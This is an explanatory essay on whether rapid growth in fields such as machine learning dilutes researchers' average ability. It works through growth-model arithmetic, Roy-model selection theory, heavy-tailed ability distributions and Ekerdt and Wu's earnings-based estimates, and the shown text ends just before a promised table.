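# Does the average quality of researchers fall when a field grows fast? The case of machine learning

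## Headcount and effective research input

Economists who study innovation often measure the amount of research in a field, or in a whole economy, by counting researchers, which gives everyone the same weight. But the people who join a growing field may be more or less able than those already there. If they are less able on average, the number of researchers rises faster than the research effort. Quality dilution is a fall in average ability caused by a change in who enters as the field grows.

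Machine learning, the study of programs that learn from data, has grown very fast. In *Behind the Paper Explosion*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) counted 25 times as many authors on papers submitted to ICLR, one of the field's main conferences, in 2025 as in 2017. Estimates of how much research improves AI, and forecasts based on them, often use the number of researchers as an input, so it matters whether ten times as many researchers means ten times as much research effort.

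Headcount, written L, is the number of people doing research in a field. Average ability is the research output per person that is due to the person, and not to tools, experience or the difficulty of the problems. Effective research input, written Z, is the two multiplied together:

Z = L × average ability

Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, use this definition in a study of researchers in the United States. Since the growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its parts, it follows that

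growth of Z = growth of L + growth of average ability

The last term is negative when there is dilution. The dilution rate, δ, is the percentage fall in average ability for each 1% rise in headcount. Effective input then grows at (1 − δ) times the growth rate of headcount. A tenfold increase in headcount raises effective input tenfold if δ is zero, but only about fourfold (10 to the power 0.6) if δ is 0.4, a value chosen only for illustration.

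Li and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to publications, multiplying the number of authors by papers per author to get the number of papers. But papers per author is a poor measure of average ability, because better tools and larger teams can change it even when the researchers stay the same.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) calculates an "effective number of researchers" by dividing research spending by the wage of highly educated workers. This can be mistaken for a headcount, but it differs from one because some of the money goes on equipment and materials. Clancy's review of the debate that followed, also titled *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, gives the example of an industry that spends $20 million when scientists earn $20,000 and $80 million when they earn $80,000. Its effective number of researchers is 1,000 in both years.

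Dividing research spending by the average wage does not correct for ability either, as Ekerdt and Wu show. Suppose all the spending goes on pay. Total pay is then the wage per unit of ability multiplied by total ability, Z, and the average wage is the wage per unit of ability multiplied by average ability. Dividing total pay by the average wage gives Z divided by average ability, which is the headcount, L. A field that recruits weaker people pays them less on average, so dividing by the average wage cancels out the decline in ability.

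### Average, marginal and total

Suppose 100 researchers each supply one unit of research a year, and 100 more join who each supply half a unit. Headcount doubles, effective input rises from 100 to 150, and average ability falls from 1 to 0.75, though nobody has become worse at research. The average can fall while the total rises because even an entrant well below the average adds output. Li and colleagues found something similar in computer science preprints, where new authors publish less per head than established ones but still add to the total.

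According to Ekerdt and Wu, average ability declines as a field expands whenever the marginal researcher, the person who would not be in the field if it were slightly smaller, is less able than the average one. The dilution rate, δ, measures the gap between them. If δ is 0.4, the marginal researcher has 60% of average ability. If δ were 1, new entrants would contribute nothing. Total research input would fall only if they reduced their colleagues' contributions by more than they added, for instance by using up their supervisors' time. The claim that average ability has fallen is therefore much weaker than the claim that a field has grown too large to benefit from more people.

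### The idea production function

To get from research input to progress, growth economists use an idea production function, an equation that relates the flow of new ideas to the stock of existing ideas and to effective research input:

dA/dt = A^φ × Z^λ

Here A is the stock of ideas and dA/dt is the rate at which new ones arrive. The equation omits a constant that sets the units. Nobody can count ideas directly, so in practice A measures what the ideas achieve. For a whole economy it is usually total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital. For software it can be efficiency, meaning how little computation a program needs to reach a given level of performance.

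The exponent φ (phi) measures how the existing stock of ideas affects the ease of finding new ones. In *Growth and Ideas*, Jones (2004) describes two forces that φ combines. Past discoveries can make today's researchers more productive, an effect known as standing on shoulders, which pushes φ up. Researchers may also find the obvious ideas first, leaving ones that are harder to find, which pushes φ down. If the second force is stronger, φ is negative.

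The exponent λ (lambda) measures how the flow of ideas responds to the amount of research done at the same time. At λ = 1, doubling the research doubles the flow. Below 1, the flow grows more slowly than the research because researchers duplicate or obstruct one another's work. At λ = 0.75, ten times the effective input produces about 5.6 times the flow. Jones treats research input as human capital rather than a number of people, but all workers in that model have the same amount of it, so adding researchers cannot lower the average. Ekerdt and Wu let workers differ and choose their occupations, which makes dilution possible.

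The long-run behaviour of the equation takes a few lines to derive. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of ideas:

growth of A = A^(φ − 1) × Z^λ

When φ is below 1, the first factor on the right shrinks as ideas accumulate. Growth can stay constant only if research input rises just fast enough to compensate, which requires (1 − φ) × growth of A to equal λ × growth of Z. Rearranged, this is the steady-state relation:

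growth of A = λ/(1 − φ) × growth of Z

Models with this property are called semi-endogenous growth models. Steady progress in them needs a steadily growing research input, because ideas get harder to find. (The early models of the 1990s assumed that φ equals 1, in which case a constant number of researchers could sustain constant growth.)

The ratio λ/(1 − φ) is the returns to research effort, r. On a steady growth path, r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. It also equals the growth rate of output divided by the growth rate of input. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) describes this division as a rough way to estimate r when data are scarce. The accuracy of the estimate is limited by the accuracy of the input series.

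If a field's efficiency grows by 5% a year and its headcount by 10%, an analyst who treats headcount as research input concludes that r is 0.5, which implies a φ of −1 if λ is 1. But if average ability has been falling by 4% a year, effective input has grown by only 6%, so r is about 0.83 and φ is −0.2. By overstating the growth of Z, the analyst has underestimated how productive research is.

The error also affects predictions. If research input in this field stopped growing, progress would slow from 5% a year to 2.5% after ten years with a φ of −1, but only to about 3.1% with a φ of −0.2.

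Ekerdt and Wu consider the United States between 1960 and 2017, when the number of researchers rose more than sixfold while total factor productivity grew at a roughly constant rate. If the quality of researchers did not change, these figures imply a φ of −0.8. Long-run growth depends heavily on φ. In a standard model with the labour force growing by 1% a year, income per person grows by 0.33% a year if φ is −2 and by 2% if φ is 0.5. Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI cite an earlier version of Ekerdt and Wu's argument as a warning that even spending figures adjusted for wages may miss a gap between the marginal and the average researcher.

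### Other reasons for falling output per head

A fall in output per researcher is not by itself evidence of dilution. Bloom and colleagues measured output as the percentage growth of a technology or of productivity, and found such a fall in almost every area they examined. At least four causes other than dilution could produce it. It helps to ask how each would affect output per researcher if headcount stopped growing.

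The most discussed explanation is that ideas get harder to find, which is the case of φ below 1. This does not depend on who the researchers are or how many there are, so if recruitment stopped, the same people would still produce smaller and smaller percentage gains. Clancy gives a simplified example from American corn. Between 1980 and 2008, agricultural research stayed roughly constant and yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year, so their growth rate fell from 1.5% to 1.0%. Constant effort produced constant absolute gains, which means φ is zero in the notation above. Some critics of Bloom and colleagues would say that ideas had not become harder to find in such a case, so part of the dispute is about definitions. Clancy also notes that changes in research institutions, such as the retreat of companies from basic science, might account for some of the decline.

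Duplication and crowding, the case of λ below 1, are easier to confuse with dilution. Both make each added researcher contribute less than the one before, and both stop getting worse when headcount stops growing. If the dilution rate is constant, the flow of ideas rises with headcount to the power λ(1 − δ), and only that product can be estimated from data on headcount and output. A λ of 0.6 without dilution fits the data as well as a δ of 0.4 without crowding.

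Ekerdt and Wu distinguish crowding, which depends on the number of researchers, from dilution, which depends on their share of the workforce. If a country's population and its number of researchers both doubled, the research sector would draw the same fraction of people from the same distribution of talent, so average ability would not change. But twice as many people would be at risk of duplicating one another's work. They add that dilution should alter the spread of researchers' earnings while crowding should not, so data on individuals can help separate the two effects in a way that totals cannot.

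Ekerdt and Wu (2026) call the dilution of researcher quality transitional. In a fuller version of their model, in the supplement to *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, the long-run growth rate is the same with selection into research as without it, because the share of researchers eventually stabilises. The transition can be long, though. By their count, researchers rose from 0.6% of the American labour force in 1960 to 1.4% in 2017. A single field such as machine learning can expand for a long time by drawing people from other fields, and the share that matters for it is presumably its share of the people who could plausibly join.

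If recruitment into a diluted field levelled off, average ability would eventually stop falling, but nothing in the mechanism would raise it again. If researchers who entered earlier had passed through a narrower selection, the average might keep falling for some years as they retired. Ekerdt and Wu's model omits this delay because it redraws every worker's ability at each moment.

Newcomers may also have more to learn. Bloom and colleagues summarise work by the economist Benjamin Jones, who found that inventors were receiving their first patent at a later age and that research teams were getting larger. Jones attributes this to the accumulation of knowledge, which lengthens the training people need to reach the frontier of a subject. If he is right, a recent entrant can be as able as an earlier one and still produce less at the same career stage. The training needed would keep growing as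 long as discoveries continued, even after headcount stopped growing.

The clearest difference between inexperience and dilution is that output per head would recover from inexperience if recruitment stopped. If a field doubles every two years and nobody leaves, half of its members always have less than two years in it, but without new recruits they would gain experience. This assumes that researchers improve with practice, and there is some evidence against that. In a seminar announced by the Max Planck Institute (2020), Bruce Weinberg of Ohio State University reported on 5.6 million biomedical articles and found that the quality of research declines steadily over a career. The decline is easy to miss because the most able authors keep publishing longest. If the same held in machine learning, a young workforce would improve quality, and inexperience could not explain a fall.

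Waiting for a field to stop growing is seldom practical, and publication and patent records are not enough on their own. They usually date a career from a person's first appearance in the data, so the current year always equals the year of entry plus the years of experience. As Ekerdt and Wu point out, no statistical method can then fully separate a weaker cohort from a less experienced one without a further assumption.

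## When selection theory predicts weaker entrants

Career data alone cannot settle whether cohorts get weaker, so it helps to know when theory gives reason to expect it. Economists usually start from the Roy model, which the economist A. D. Roy published in 1951 to explain the distribution of incomes. According to Williams (2015), *Self-selection*, Roy's contemporaries treated that distribution as an accident of history, but Roy asked what it would look like if people chose their occupations deliberately.

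### How people choose between research and other work

Roy imagined a village with two occupations, hunting rabbits and fishing. As *The Roy Model* (Taber, 2015) describes it, everyone knows how many rabbits and how many fish they could catch, and the market sets a price for each. A person's wage in either occupation is their catch multiplied by the price, and everyone takes the occupation with the higher wage. The people who are best at an occupation do not always choose it.

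The same model applies to research as to fishing. The field pays a certain rate per unit of research, and people join if that rate multiplied by their research ability is more than they could earn elsewhere. The lowest rate at which someone would join is therefore their pay elsewhere divided by their research ability. If the field raises its rate to grow, people with the lowest ratios join first, so the order depends on pay elsewhere as well as research ability.

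The table gives an invented example with four people. Their research ability is the same in both labour markets, and only their pay elsewhere differs.

| Research ability (units a year) | Pay elsewhere if alternatives are similar | Rate needed per unit | Pay elsewhere if alternatives are very unequal | Rate needed per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $60,000 | $6,000 | $200,000 | $20,000 |
| 8 | $56,000 | $7,000 | $96,000 | $12,000 |
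| 6 | $54,000 | $9,000 | $48,000 | $8,000 |
| 5 | $50,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 | $6,000 |

When alternatives are similar, the best researcher joins first, and average ability falls from 10 to 9, 8 and then 7.25 as the others follow. Dilution occurs because each newcomer is below the average of those already there. When alternatives are very unequal, the weakest researcher joins first because other employers offer that person so little, and the best joins last because they had a much better job elsewhere. The average then rises from 5 to 5.5, 6.3 and 7.25.

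In both markets the people who are good at research are also good at other work. The difference lies in how much earnings vary. Taber shows that when the two abilities are perfectly correlated, the most able people all go to the occupation in which ability varies more in proportional terms, so the best hunters may well be out fishing. When the abilities are unrelated or negatively related, each occupation gets people who are better than average at it. If the logarithms of both abilities follow normal distributions, selection into research is positive when

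correlation between the two abilities < spread of research ability ÷ spread of ability at other work

where "spread" means the standard deviation of the logarithm. If research ability varies more than ability at other work, the right-hand side is above 1 and the condition always holds. It fails only if other work rewards talent more steeply and largely the same people are good at both. The demand for researchers does not affect the direction of selection. A higher rate of pay changes how many people join, and so how strong the selection is.

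Unlike Roy's villagers, who earn in proportion to their catch, many researchers are not paid according to their output. Selection then depends more on the spread of pay than on the spread of ability. A university that pays everyone on the same scale will tend to lose people with good alternatives, however much research they could do.

Williams describes a well-known application of this idea to migration, by the economist George Borjas. Borjas showed that whether migrants are more skilled than those who stay depends on which country rewards skill more. Migrants come from the top of the skill distribution when incomes are more unequal in the destination country than at home, and from the bottom when they are more equal. Earlier work had assumed that migrants are abler and more motivated than those who stay.

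This second kind of selection does occur. In the late nineteenth century, incomes were more unequal in Norway than in the United States, and almost anyone could enter America. Abramitzky, Boustan and Eriksson, whose work Williams summarises, matched Norwegian and American census records and found that among men born in Norwegian towns, those with poorer prospects were more likely to leave. The heads of the emigrants' families were 5.8 percentage points less likely to own assets than the heads of families whose sons stayed. The evidence for men from the countryside was less clear, and studies of more recent migration have found mixed support for the model.

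Most of these results do not require skills to be normally distributed. Heckman and Honore (1990), in *The Empirical Content of the Roy Model*, found that any log-concave distribution is enough, which roughly means one with a single peak and no very heavy tails. They also gave counterexamples from outside that class.

Ekerdt and Wu add a decision about whether to go to college. Research can then grow by attracting graduates from other jobs or by drawing in people who would otherwise not have gone to college. The marginal researcher may be better than average on one route and worse on the other, so the effect on average quality depends on which route supplies most of the growth. Machine learning can similarly recruit working physicists and software engineers or train more students.

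### Heavy-tailed ability

The Roy model gives the direction of the change in average ability. The size depends on how ability is spread across the people who might join. A common choice for very unequal quantities is the Pareto distribution, in which the share of people with ability above x is

share above x = (m/x)^α

Here m is the lowest ability in the pool, and the exponent α determines how quickly people become rarer as ability rises. Doubling the ability level cuts the number of people above it to a quarter if α = 2, but only to about 35% if α = 1.5, so the upper tail is heavier with the smaller exponent.

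Suppose the field takes exactly the best people from the pool, a share s of it. Setting the share above x equal to s and solving for x gives the ability of the marginal researcher:

marginal ability = m × s^(−1/α)

In a Pareto distribution with α above 1, the average above any cut-off is α/(α − 1) times the cut-off. It follows that

average ability = α/(α − 1) × m × s^(−1/α)

Headcount is s multiplied by the size of the pool. Effective research input is headcount multiplied by average ability, so for a pool of fixed size it varies as s^(1 − 1/α). A 1% rise in headcount lowers average ability by 1/α per cent, so the dilution rate δ is 1/α. The ratio of the marginal researcher's ability to the average is 1 − 1/α, which gives the same δ.

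The next table applies this to a tenfold expansion.

| α | Dilution rate δ | Average ability afterwards, as a share of its old level | Increase in effective input | Increase in headcount needed to double effective input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 22% | 2.2 times | 8 times |
| 2 | 0.50 | 32% | 3.2 times | 4 times |
| 3 | 0.33 | 46% | 4.6 times | 2.8 times |

Dilution is worse when the tail is heavier, even though a heavy tail means more exceptional people. Under strict selection, those people are already in the field, and they account for so much of its output that later recruits add little by comparison. The dilution rate is also the same at every stage of growth, so expanding from the top 0.01% of the pool to the top 0.1% lowers the average by the same proportion as expanding from the top 1% to the top 10%.

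This result can hold even if a field does not take people strictly from the top. *The Allocation of Talent and U.S. Economic Growth* (Hsieh, Hurst and colleagues, 2019) uses a model in which each person has a separate talent for each of 67 occupations, one of which is work at home. Talents are drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution, and people choose the occupation that offers them the most. Average quality in an occupation again falls as a power of the share of people who work in it. If an occupation raises its pay per unit of skill, weaker people join, and the fall in average quality exactly offsets the increase, so average earnings do not change.

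Hsieh and colleagues used the spread of American wages within occupations to estimate the exponent that corresponds to α. Their estimates range from 1.24 to 1.42 and average 1.36. Taken literally, that average implies a δ of 0.74, so a tenfold rise in headcount would less than double effective input. However, the response of labour supply to wages suggests that talent varies less, and the compromise value in their main calculations implies a δ of about 0.56. Both figures describe the whole labour market and include the effect of spending on education, so they are only a loose guide to research. Wages may also vary more or less than research output does.

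### Imperfect selection

Nobody can rank people by research ability before they have done any research. People get into a field through grades, contacts, persistence, interest and being in the right place. Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between whatever gets people in and what makes them good at research, and suppose that both follow normal distributions. Someone who is two standard deviations above the mean on the entry criterion will then be, on average, 2ρ standard deviations above the mean in ability. If the field takes the top share s on the entry criterion,

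average ability = ρ × h/s

in standard deviations above the mean of the pool, where h is the height of the standard normal curve at the cut-off. For the top 0.1%, h/s is 3.37, and for the top 1% it is 2.67. Expanding from one to the other therefore lowers average ability by 0.70ρ standard deviations. Expanding again to the top 10% lowers it by a further 0.91ρ.

Taber and Williams derive the averages in the Roy model from the same property of the normal distribution. In that model, the entry criterion is the log of what a person would earn in research minus the log of what they would earn elsewhere. When selection into research is negative, ρ is negative and average ability rises as the field grows.

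Converting standard deviations of ability into research output requires a further assumption, here that each one multiplies output by about 2.7 (the logarithm of output has a standard deviation of 1). Expanding the field from the top 0.1% to the top 1% then raises effective input about 5 times if ρ is 1, 7.1 times if it is 0.5 and 8.7 times if it is 0.2. With ρ near zero there is almost no dilution, but only because the field's researchers were never much better than the rest of the pool.

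The same is true with heavy tails if people choose their work for reasons unrelated to ability. Hsieh and colleagues consider a population in which some people choose occupations by talent and others by taste. If everyone chooses by taste, average quality does not depend on how many people join. If half do, the exponent on the share halves, so a δ of 0.5 becomes 0.25.

Sociologists of science have argued about this question since the 1960s. Derek Price, a historian of science, held that the number of good scientists would grow more slowly than the total number of scientists. Cole and Meyer (1985), in *Little science, big science revisited*, tested this claim on American academic physics between 1963 and 1975. They counted new assistant professors in doctorate-granting departments, and found that the number rose sharply in the early 1960s and then fell sharply. They then measured the proportion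 of each cohort who had published something that other scientists cited within three years of their appointment. This proportion hardly changed, and Cole and Meyer concluded that the number of scientists able to contribute rises in line with the total.

If universities had been choosing strictly by ability from an unchanging pool, the smaller cohorts should have been better. A low ρ would explain why they were not. But a single citation is a low standard, and a cohort could lose many of its best members while the same proportion still met it. The result is evidence against a collapse in quality when physics expanded, but we can infer little from it about average output.

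ρ may also change as a field grows. A rise of about 26%, for example from 0.40 to just over 0.50, would fully offset the effect of selecting the top 1% instead of the top 0.1%. Longer trial periods or better tests might raise ρ that much. Hurried recruitment could lower ρ, and therefore average ability, even if the share selected stayed the same.

Stricter selection can also make things worse. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection is Worse*, simulated 50 firms, each with high or low skill. A firm's performance was its skill plus luck, which stayed the same for the firm's whole life. In each period, new firms replaced the 10% with the lowest performance. When luck followed a normal distribution, the proportion of skilled firms rose steadily. When luck came from a distribution with very long tails, the proportion rose at first and then fell back towards one half, where it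 had started, because extreme performance was by then mostly a sign of extreme luck. This decline disappeared when firms drew new luck in each period.

Their assumptions about skill and luck can be applied to a single round of recruitment. When luck is long-tailed, skilled people make up 51% of the top 1% of performers and 59% of the top 12.5%. A field that had been recruiting only the top 1% would therefore raise its share of skilled recruits by expanding to the top 12.5%. This could matter where a single early success, such as one celebrated paper, decides who gets in and keeps helping that person for years. The effect is less likely where researchers have to prove themselves repeatedly.

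### Conditions that offset or reverse dilution

The figures so far assume a fixed pool. Dilution depends on the share of the pool that the field takes, not on headcount, so there is no dilution if the pool grows as fast as the field. If ability follows a Pareto distribution, average ability falls at 1/α times the difference between the growth rates of headcount and the pool. If headcount grows tenfold and the pool fivefold, the share taken doubles. With α = 2, average ability then falls by 29%, compared with 68% for a fixed pool, and effective input rises 7.1 times instead of 3.2 times.

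This works only if the people added to the pool are as able as those already in it. A country can increase its supply of graduates by admitting weaker students to college, but then the dilution has only happened earlier. Ekerdt and Wu attribute most of the decline they estimate in the average quality of American researchers to the expansion of college education.

Falling barriers enlarge the pool without bringing in weaker entrants, because the people they let in were already able. White men made up 94% of American doctors and lawyers in 1960 and 62% in 2010, according to Hsieh and colleagues. Sandra Day O'Connor, later a Supreme Court justice, finished third in her class at Stanford Law School in 1952 and could find work only as a legal secretary. Assuming that any change in talent was the same across groups, Hsieh and colleagues attribute between 20% and 40% of the growth in American output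 per person from 1960 to 2010 to a better allocation of talent.

Suppose a field takes the best 100 of 1,000 men and excludes 1,000 equally able women. If it drops the exclusion and doubles in size, it still takes the top 10% of its pool, and average ability does not change. If it drops the exclusion but stays the same size, it takes the top 5%, and average ability rises by 41% with α = 2.

In the model of Hsieh and colleagues, discrimination keeps all but the most talented women out of law. As discrimination declines, the average ability of female lawyers falls even while the profession as a whole improves. A decline in the average ability of women entering the profession can therefore be a misleading sign of how the whole profession is changing.

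Higher pay can also raise average ability if it attracts people from better-paid work. The four people in the first table illustrate this, and there is some evidence of it in labour markets. Shu's *Selection, Structural Transformation, and the Cost Disease of Services* uses American data to follow workers who moved out of manufacturing. Those who went into professional services earned more than the people already there, while those who went into education, health and public services earned less. The conventional selection model does not capture this difference. In professional services, the estimated effect of selection on productivity growth is 10 percentage points higher in Shu's more general model than in the conventional one.

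Earnings are an imperfect measure of ability, and people who come from another industry may be paid more for their experience. Still, Shu's results cast doubt on the assumption that growth always lowers average ability in a skilled occupation. Much may depend on how a field raises its pay. Applied to occupations, Borjas's migration model implies that a field will draw from the top of other occupations if the largest increases go to its best researchers. An equal increase for everyone is worth proportionally more to people on modest salaries.

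A field can become more selective as it grows if applicants increase faster than places. Suppose α is 2, and that 1,000 people used to apply for 100 places and 30,000 now apply for 1,000. The number of places has grown tenfold, but the acceptance rate has fallen from 10% to 3.3%. If the new applicants are as able as the old ones, and the field can recognise ability, the average quality of those accepted rises by 73%. If none of the new applicants is any good, the field has to take all of the original 1,000 to fill its places, and the average falls by 68%. The acceptance rate is the same in both cases, so you can't tell from it alone whether quality has risen or fallen. The acceptance rate can also fall because each person sends out more applications.

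### Weaker motives

People who worry about booms in science are often more concerned with researchers' motives than their ability. Loeb (2016) argues in *Scaling Science* that as research becomes a larger and better-paid profession, it attracts proportionally more careerists and fewer people driven by curiosity. Loeb, a biomedical engineer, believes that curious people have made most of the major advances in basic science, and fears that they will leave as discussion turns from science to politics.

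The essay has no data on motives. It includes a rough guess that the rate of important advances has risen at least tenfold since the 1960s, while the number of people in research has risen about a hundredfold. Harder problems or duplicated work could explain this gap just as well. Loeb sees the difficulty and remarks that if discovery slowed, people would assume the remaining problems were harder.

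Part of the argument follows from selection theory. Some people like research enough to do it for less than they could earn elsewhere, and when pay is low, they make up a large part of the field. As pay rises, people who like research less join too, so researchers like research less on average even if nobody's feelings change. Ekerdt and Wu's model leaves this out because it gives everyone in an occupation the same non-financial reward per unit of ability.

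Lower average interest in the subject does not necessarily reduce research output per person. Output falls only if people with less interest produce less than equally able people with more, and if this loss exceeds any gain from attracting people with good alternatives. A rise in pay might well make a field's researchers less devoted but more talented on average. If weak motivation does reduce what newcomers produce, the reduction counts as quality dilution in the sense used here, since it is due to the person, but measures of ability such as test scores would not detect it.

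Careerist behaviour may also have little to do with who enters. Loeb estimates that 100 grant holders would have produced about 40 proposals a year in the 1970s and would produce about 1,000 now, because each laboratory needs more grants and fewer applications succeed. Conditions like these would push even people who joined out of curiosity towards safe, publishable work. If this pressure is the main cause of careerism, choosing recruits more carefully would not solve the problem.

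The best test would be to ask new doctoral students the same questions about their motives every year, before and during a boom, and later compare the output of students who had similar test scores and training but different reasons for joining. Applicants soon learn to say they are curious, so the answers would have to be confidential and play no part in admission.

A sudden rise in pay would provide another test, since more of the people who entered just after it should have come for the money. Those people should be the first to leave when pay falls again, and their earlier work would show whether they had produced less than others with the same experience. A study should also compare newcomers with established researchers in the same years, because if both groups had moved towards safer work to the same extent, the more likely cause would be the conditions they shared.

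## Evidence from researchers' earnings

Few surveys cover researchers' motives, but governments have decades of earnings records. If employers pay people roughly in line with what they produce, earnings should reflect changes in who becomes a researcher. Bloom and colleagues used American wages to convert research spending into a number of researchers. Ekerdt and Wu later used individual earnings to estimate researchers' average ability, and concluded that this average had roughly halved since 1960.

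### Dividing research spending by wages

Bloom and colleagues measure research productivity by dividing the growth rate of a technology, or of total factor productivity, by the effective number of researchers. They calculate that number by dividing research spending by the average earnings of college-educated workers. Doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many effective researchers as it did in the early 1970s. According to figures that Ekerdt and Wu cite, research effort across the whole American economy has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has stayed flat or declined.

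This method works only if the average ability of college graduates stays constant. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”*, acknowledge that graduates may have become less talented as more people went to college. They write that the college wage would then understate the rise in pay for a graduate of constant quality and "hence overstate the rise in research productivity". They are right about wages, but this would understate the rise in research productivity.

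To see why, let p be what employers pay for one unit of ability, and suppose that p is the same in all graduate work. If all research spending goes on pay, it equals p × Z. The average graduate earns p multiplied by the average ability of graduates. Dividing one by the other gives

measured input = Z ÷ average ability of graduates

If college graduates' average ability falls by 1% a year, dividing research spending by their average wage gives a measured input that grows one percentage point a year faster than Z. Research productivity has this input in its denominator, so it appears to fall one point a year faster than it really does. Suppose that research spending grows by 8% a year and p by 4%, so Z grows by 4%. Graduates' average wage then grows by only 3%, so measured input grows by 5%. If technology improves at a steady rate, true research productivity falls by 4% a year and measured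 research productivity by 5%.

Since Z is headcount multiplied by researchers' average ability, the same equation can also take this form:

measured input = L × (average ability of researchers ÷ average ability of graduates)

Dividing research spending by researchers' own average wage would give the headcount, as explained in the first section. Dividing by the average wage of all graduates corrects for dilution only if researchers have become worse relative to other graduates. If both groups decline together, the result is again the headcount. This seems to be roughly what happened in the United States, where Bloom and colleagues find that their spending-based series is very similar to a count of full-time-equivalent researchers.

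They repeat the calculations in their appendix with two other deflators. One adds 1% a year to the growth of the college wage. The other is GDP per person, which has the advantage of covering everybody, so it doesn't change merely because more people count as graduates. The table gives the annual change in research productivity for some of their cases. The college-wage column is the next column minus the one-point adjustment.

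| Measure of output | Period | College wage | College wage plus 1% a year | GDP per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total factor productivity, whole economy | 1930–2015 | −5.1% | −4.1% | −4.4% |
| Density of computer chips | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | −5.8% | −5.6% |
| Total factor productivity, US agriculture | 1970–2007 | −3.7% | −2.7% | −2.4% |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | −2.5% | −2.4% |
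| Sales of individual firms | three decades | −11.1% | −10.1% | −10.3% |

The declines are so large that neither adjustment comes close to removing them. Ekerdt and Wu report that the original figures imply a φ of −2.1 for the whole economy. Adding 1% a year to wage growth raises it to −1.5, and using GDP per person raises it to −1.6.

### Ekerdt and Wu's estimate

Ekerdt and Wu start from the National Survey of College Graduates, in which the US National Science Foundation asks people about their occupation, pay and main activity at work. They count scientists, engineers and related workers as researchers if their main activity is research or development. Job titles alone would be a poor guide, because in a third of science and engineering occupations fewer than 40% of people mainly do research. Company reports also have gaps, and Walmart, for example, reports no research and development.

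Because the survey began only in 1993, Ekerdt and Wu estimate the number of researchers in earlier years by applying the share of researchers in each detailed occupation to census records going back to 1960. Nobody can check whether those shares were the same in the 1960s, though three versions of the procedure give similar trends. By this estimate, researchers more than doubled as a share of the labour force but fell as a share of graduates, from 5.6% in 1960 to 3.7% in 2017. Their share of the labour force grew because many more people went to college.

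Their model is the Roy model with the college decision from the previous section. Each person has a general ability that is useful in any graduate job, an ability specific to research and an ability specific to other graduate work. The amount of skill a researcher supplies is their general ability multiplied by their research ability.

**Going to college.** Ekerdt and Wu infer the strength of selection into college from the spread of earnings. The share of the labour force with a degree rose from 10.5% in 1960 to 37% in 2017. If graduates are the people with the highest general ability, and ability follows the normal curve from the previous section, the average graduate was 1.73 standard deviations above the mean in 1960 but only 1.02 in 2017.

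Graduates also become more varied as colleges admit people from further down the distribution of general ability. The variance of general ability among graduates rises from 0.17 to 0.30 times the population variance, an increase of about 0.125. Over the same years, the variance of log earnings rose by 0.21 among researchers and 0.24 among other graduates, or about 0.225 on average. If selection caused the whole increase, the population variance of general ability must be about 0.225 divided by 0.125, or 1.8, giving a standard deviation of about 1.34. Ekerdt and Wu's full estimation gives 1.335. At that spread, someone one standard deviation above the mean has nearly four times the general ability of someone at the mean, so extending college to more people lowers graduates' average ability a great deal.

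To study the choice to do research, Ekerdt and Wu use people who switch between research and other graduate work. They assume that these people are close to indifferent between the two, and so resemble the marginal researcher. The survey contacted some of the same people in 2010, 2013 and 2015, including 36,889 who answered in both 2013 and 2015. About 24% of the researchers in 2013 had left research by 2015, counting only those who changed both their main activity and their occupation.

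On average across the two intervals, people who left research had been earning about 8% less than those who stayed. People who moved into research from other graduate work had been earning about 20% more than those who stayed in that work. The marginal researcher thus appears to be a little worse than the average researcher, while the marginal person in other graduate work appears to be better than the average there.

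To match these figures, Ekerdt and Wu need a correlation of 0.96 between the two specific abilities, and slightly more spread in research ability (0.258) than in ability at other work (0.210). By the condition in the previous section, selection into research is positive whatever the correlation. Selection into other work is negative because 0.96 is greater than 0.210 ÷ 0.258, which is about 0.81.

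A second survey, the Current Population Survey, shows the same pattern for a broader group. Ekerdt and Wu report that people who left science and engineering jobs had earned less than those who stayed, and that people who entered from other work had earned more than those who stayed in that work. The second difference may have little to do with ability, though, because "other graduate work" includes teaching and social work as well as engineering management. The people who move from it into research probably come mostly from its technical jobs, which pay better.

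Considering both who goes to college and which graduates become researchers, Ekerdt and Wu find in their November 2024 paper that the average ability of American researchers fell by 48.9% between 1960 and 2017. The expansion of college alone would have lowered the average by more than this, but selection among graduates raised it slightly because a smaller share of them went into research.

The July 2026 supplement extends the period to 2021 and gives the fall as 52.6%. To get a 95% confidence interval, Ekerdt and Wu re-estimated the model on 1,000 resampled versions of the data. They show the interval's limits only on a chart, where both appear to lie within a few percentage points of the estimate. The interval accounts for sampling error but not for any error in the model's assumptions.

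The supplement also includes several checks on the result. Adjusting earnings for sex, race and Hispanic origin gives a fall of 52.5%. Earnings also became more unequal among researchers under 35, which counts against the explanation that an ageing profession was being rewarded for old discoveries. Nearly all the increase in inequality occurred within detailed occupations.

Immigration affects the estimate more. The estimated fall from 1970 to 2021 is 37.6%, or 31.7% if Ekerdt and Wu attribute all differences between immigrants and other workers to ability. They regard the second figure as a limiting case, because it would require immigrants to be 85% more able on average in 2021.

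### The effect on φ

With λ equal to 1, the steady-state relation from the first section gives

φ = 1 − (growth of L + growth of average ability) ÷ growth of A

Ekerdt and Wu use headcount growth of about 2.6% a year and, as a representative figure, total factor productivity growth of 1.5% a year. With constant ability, φ is −0.72, which means that past discoveries make new ones harder. Allowing for the fall in ability raises φ to 0.07, which means that they make new ones slightly easier. If the population grows by 1% a year, this change raises the long-run growth of income per person in the simplest model from 0.58% to 1.08% a year, a factor of 1.85.

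The rate of decline they print, 0.86% a year, does not produce this result. It is 48.9% divided by 57 years, but the formula requires the logarithmic rate, which is 1.18% a year (the logarithm of 0.511 divided by 57). A rate of 1.18% gives their φ of 0.07, whereas 0.86% would give −0.15. They seem to have used the right rate in the calculation and printed the wrong one.

The discrepancy in the headcount is larger. Ekerdt and Wu report that the number of researchers rose more than sixfold, and a sixfold rise over 57 years is 3.1% a year rather than 2.6%. The next table shows how much these choices matter.

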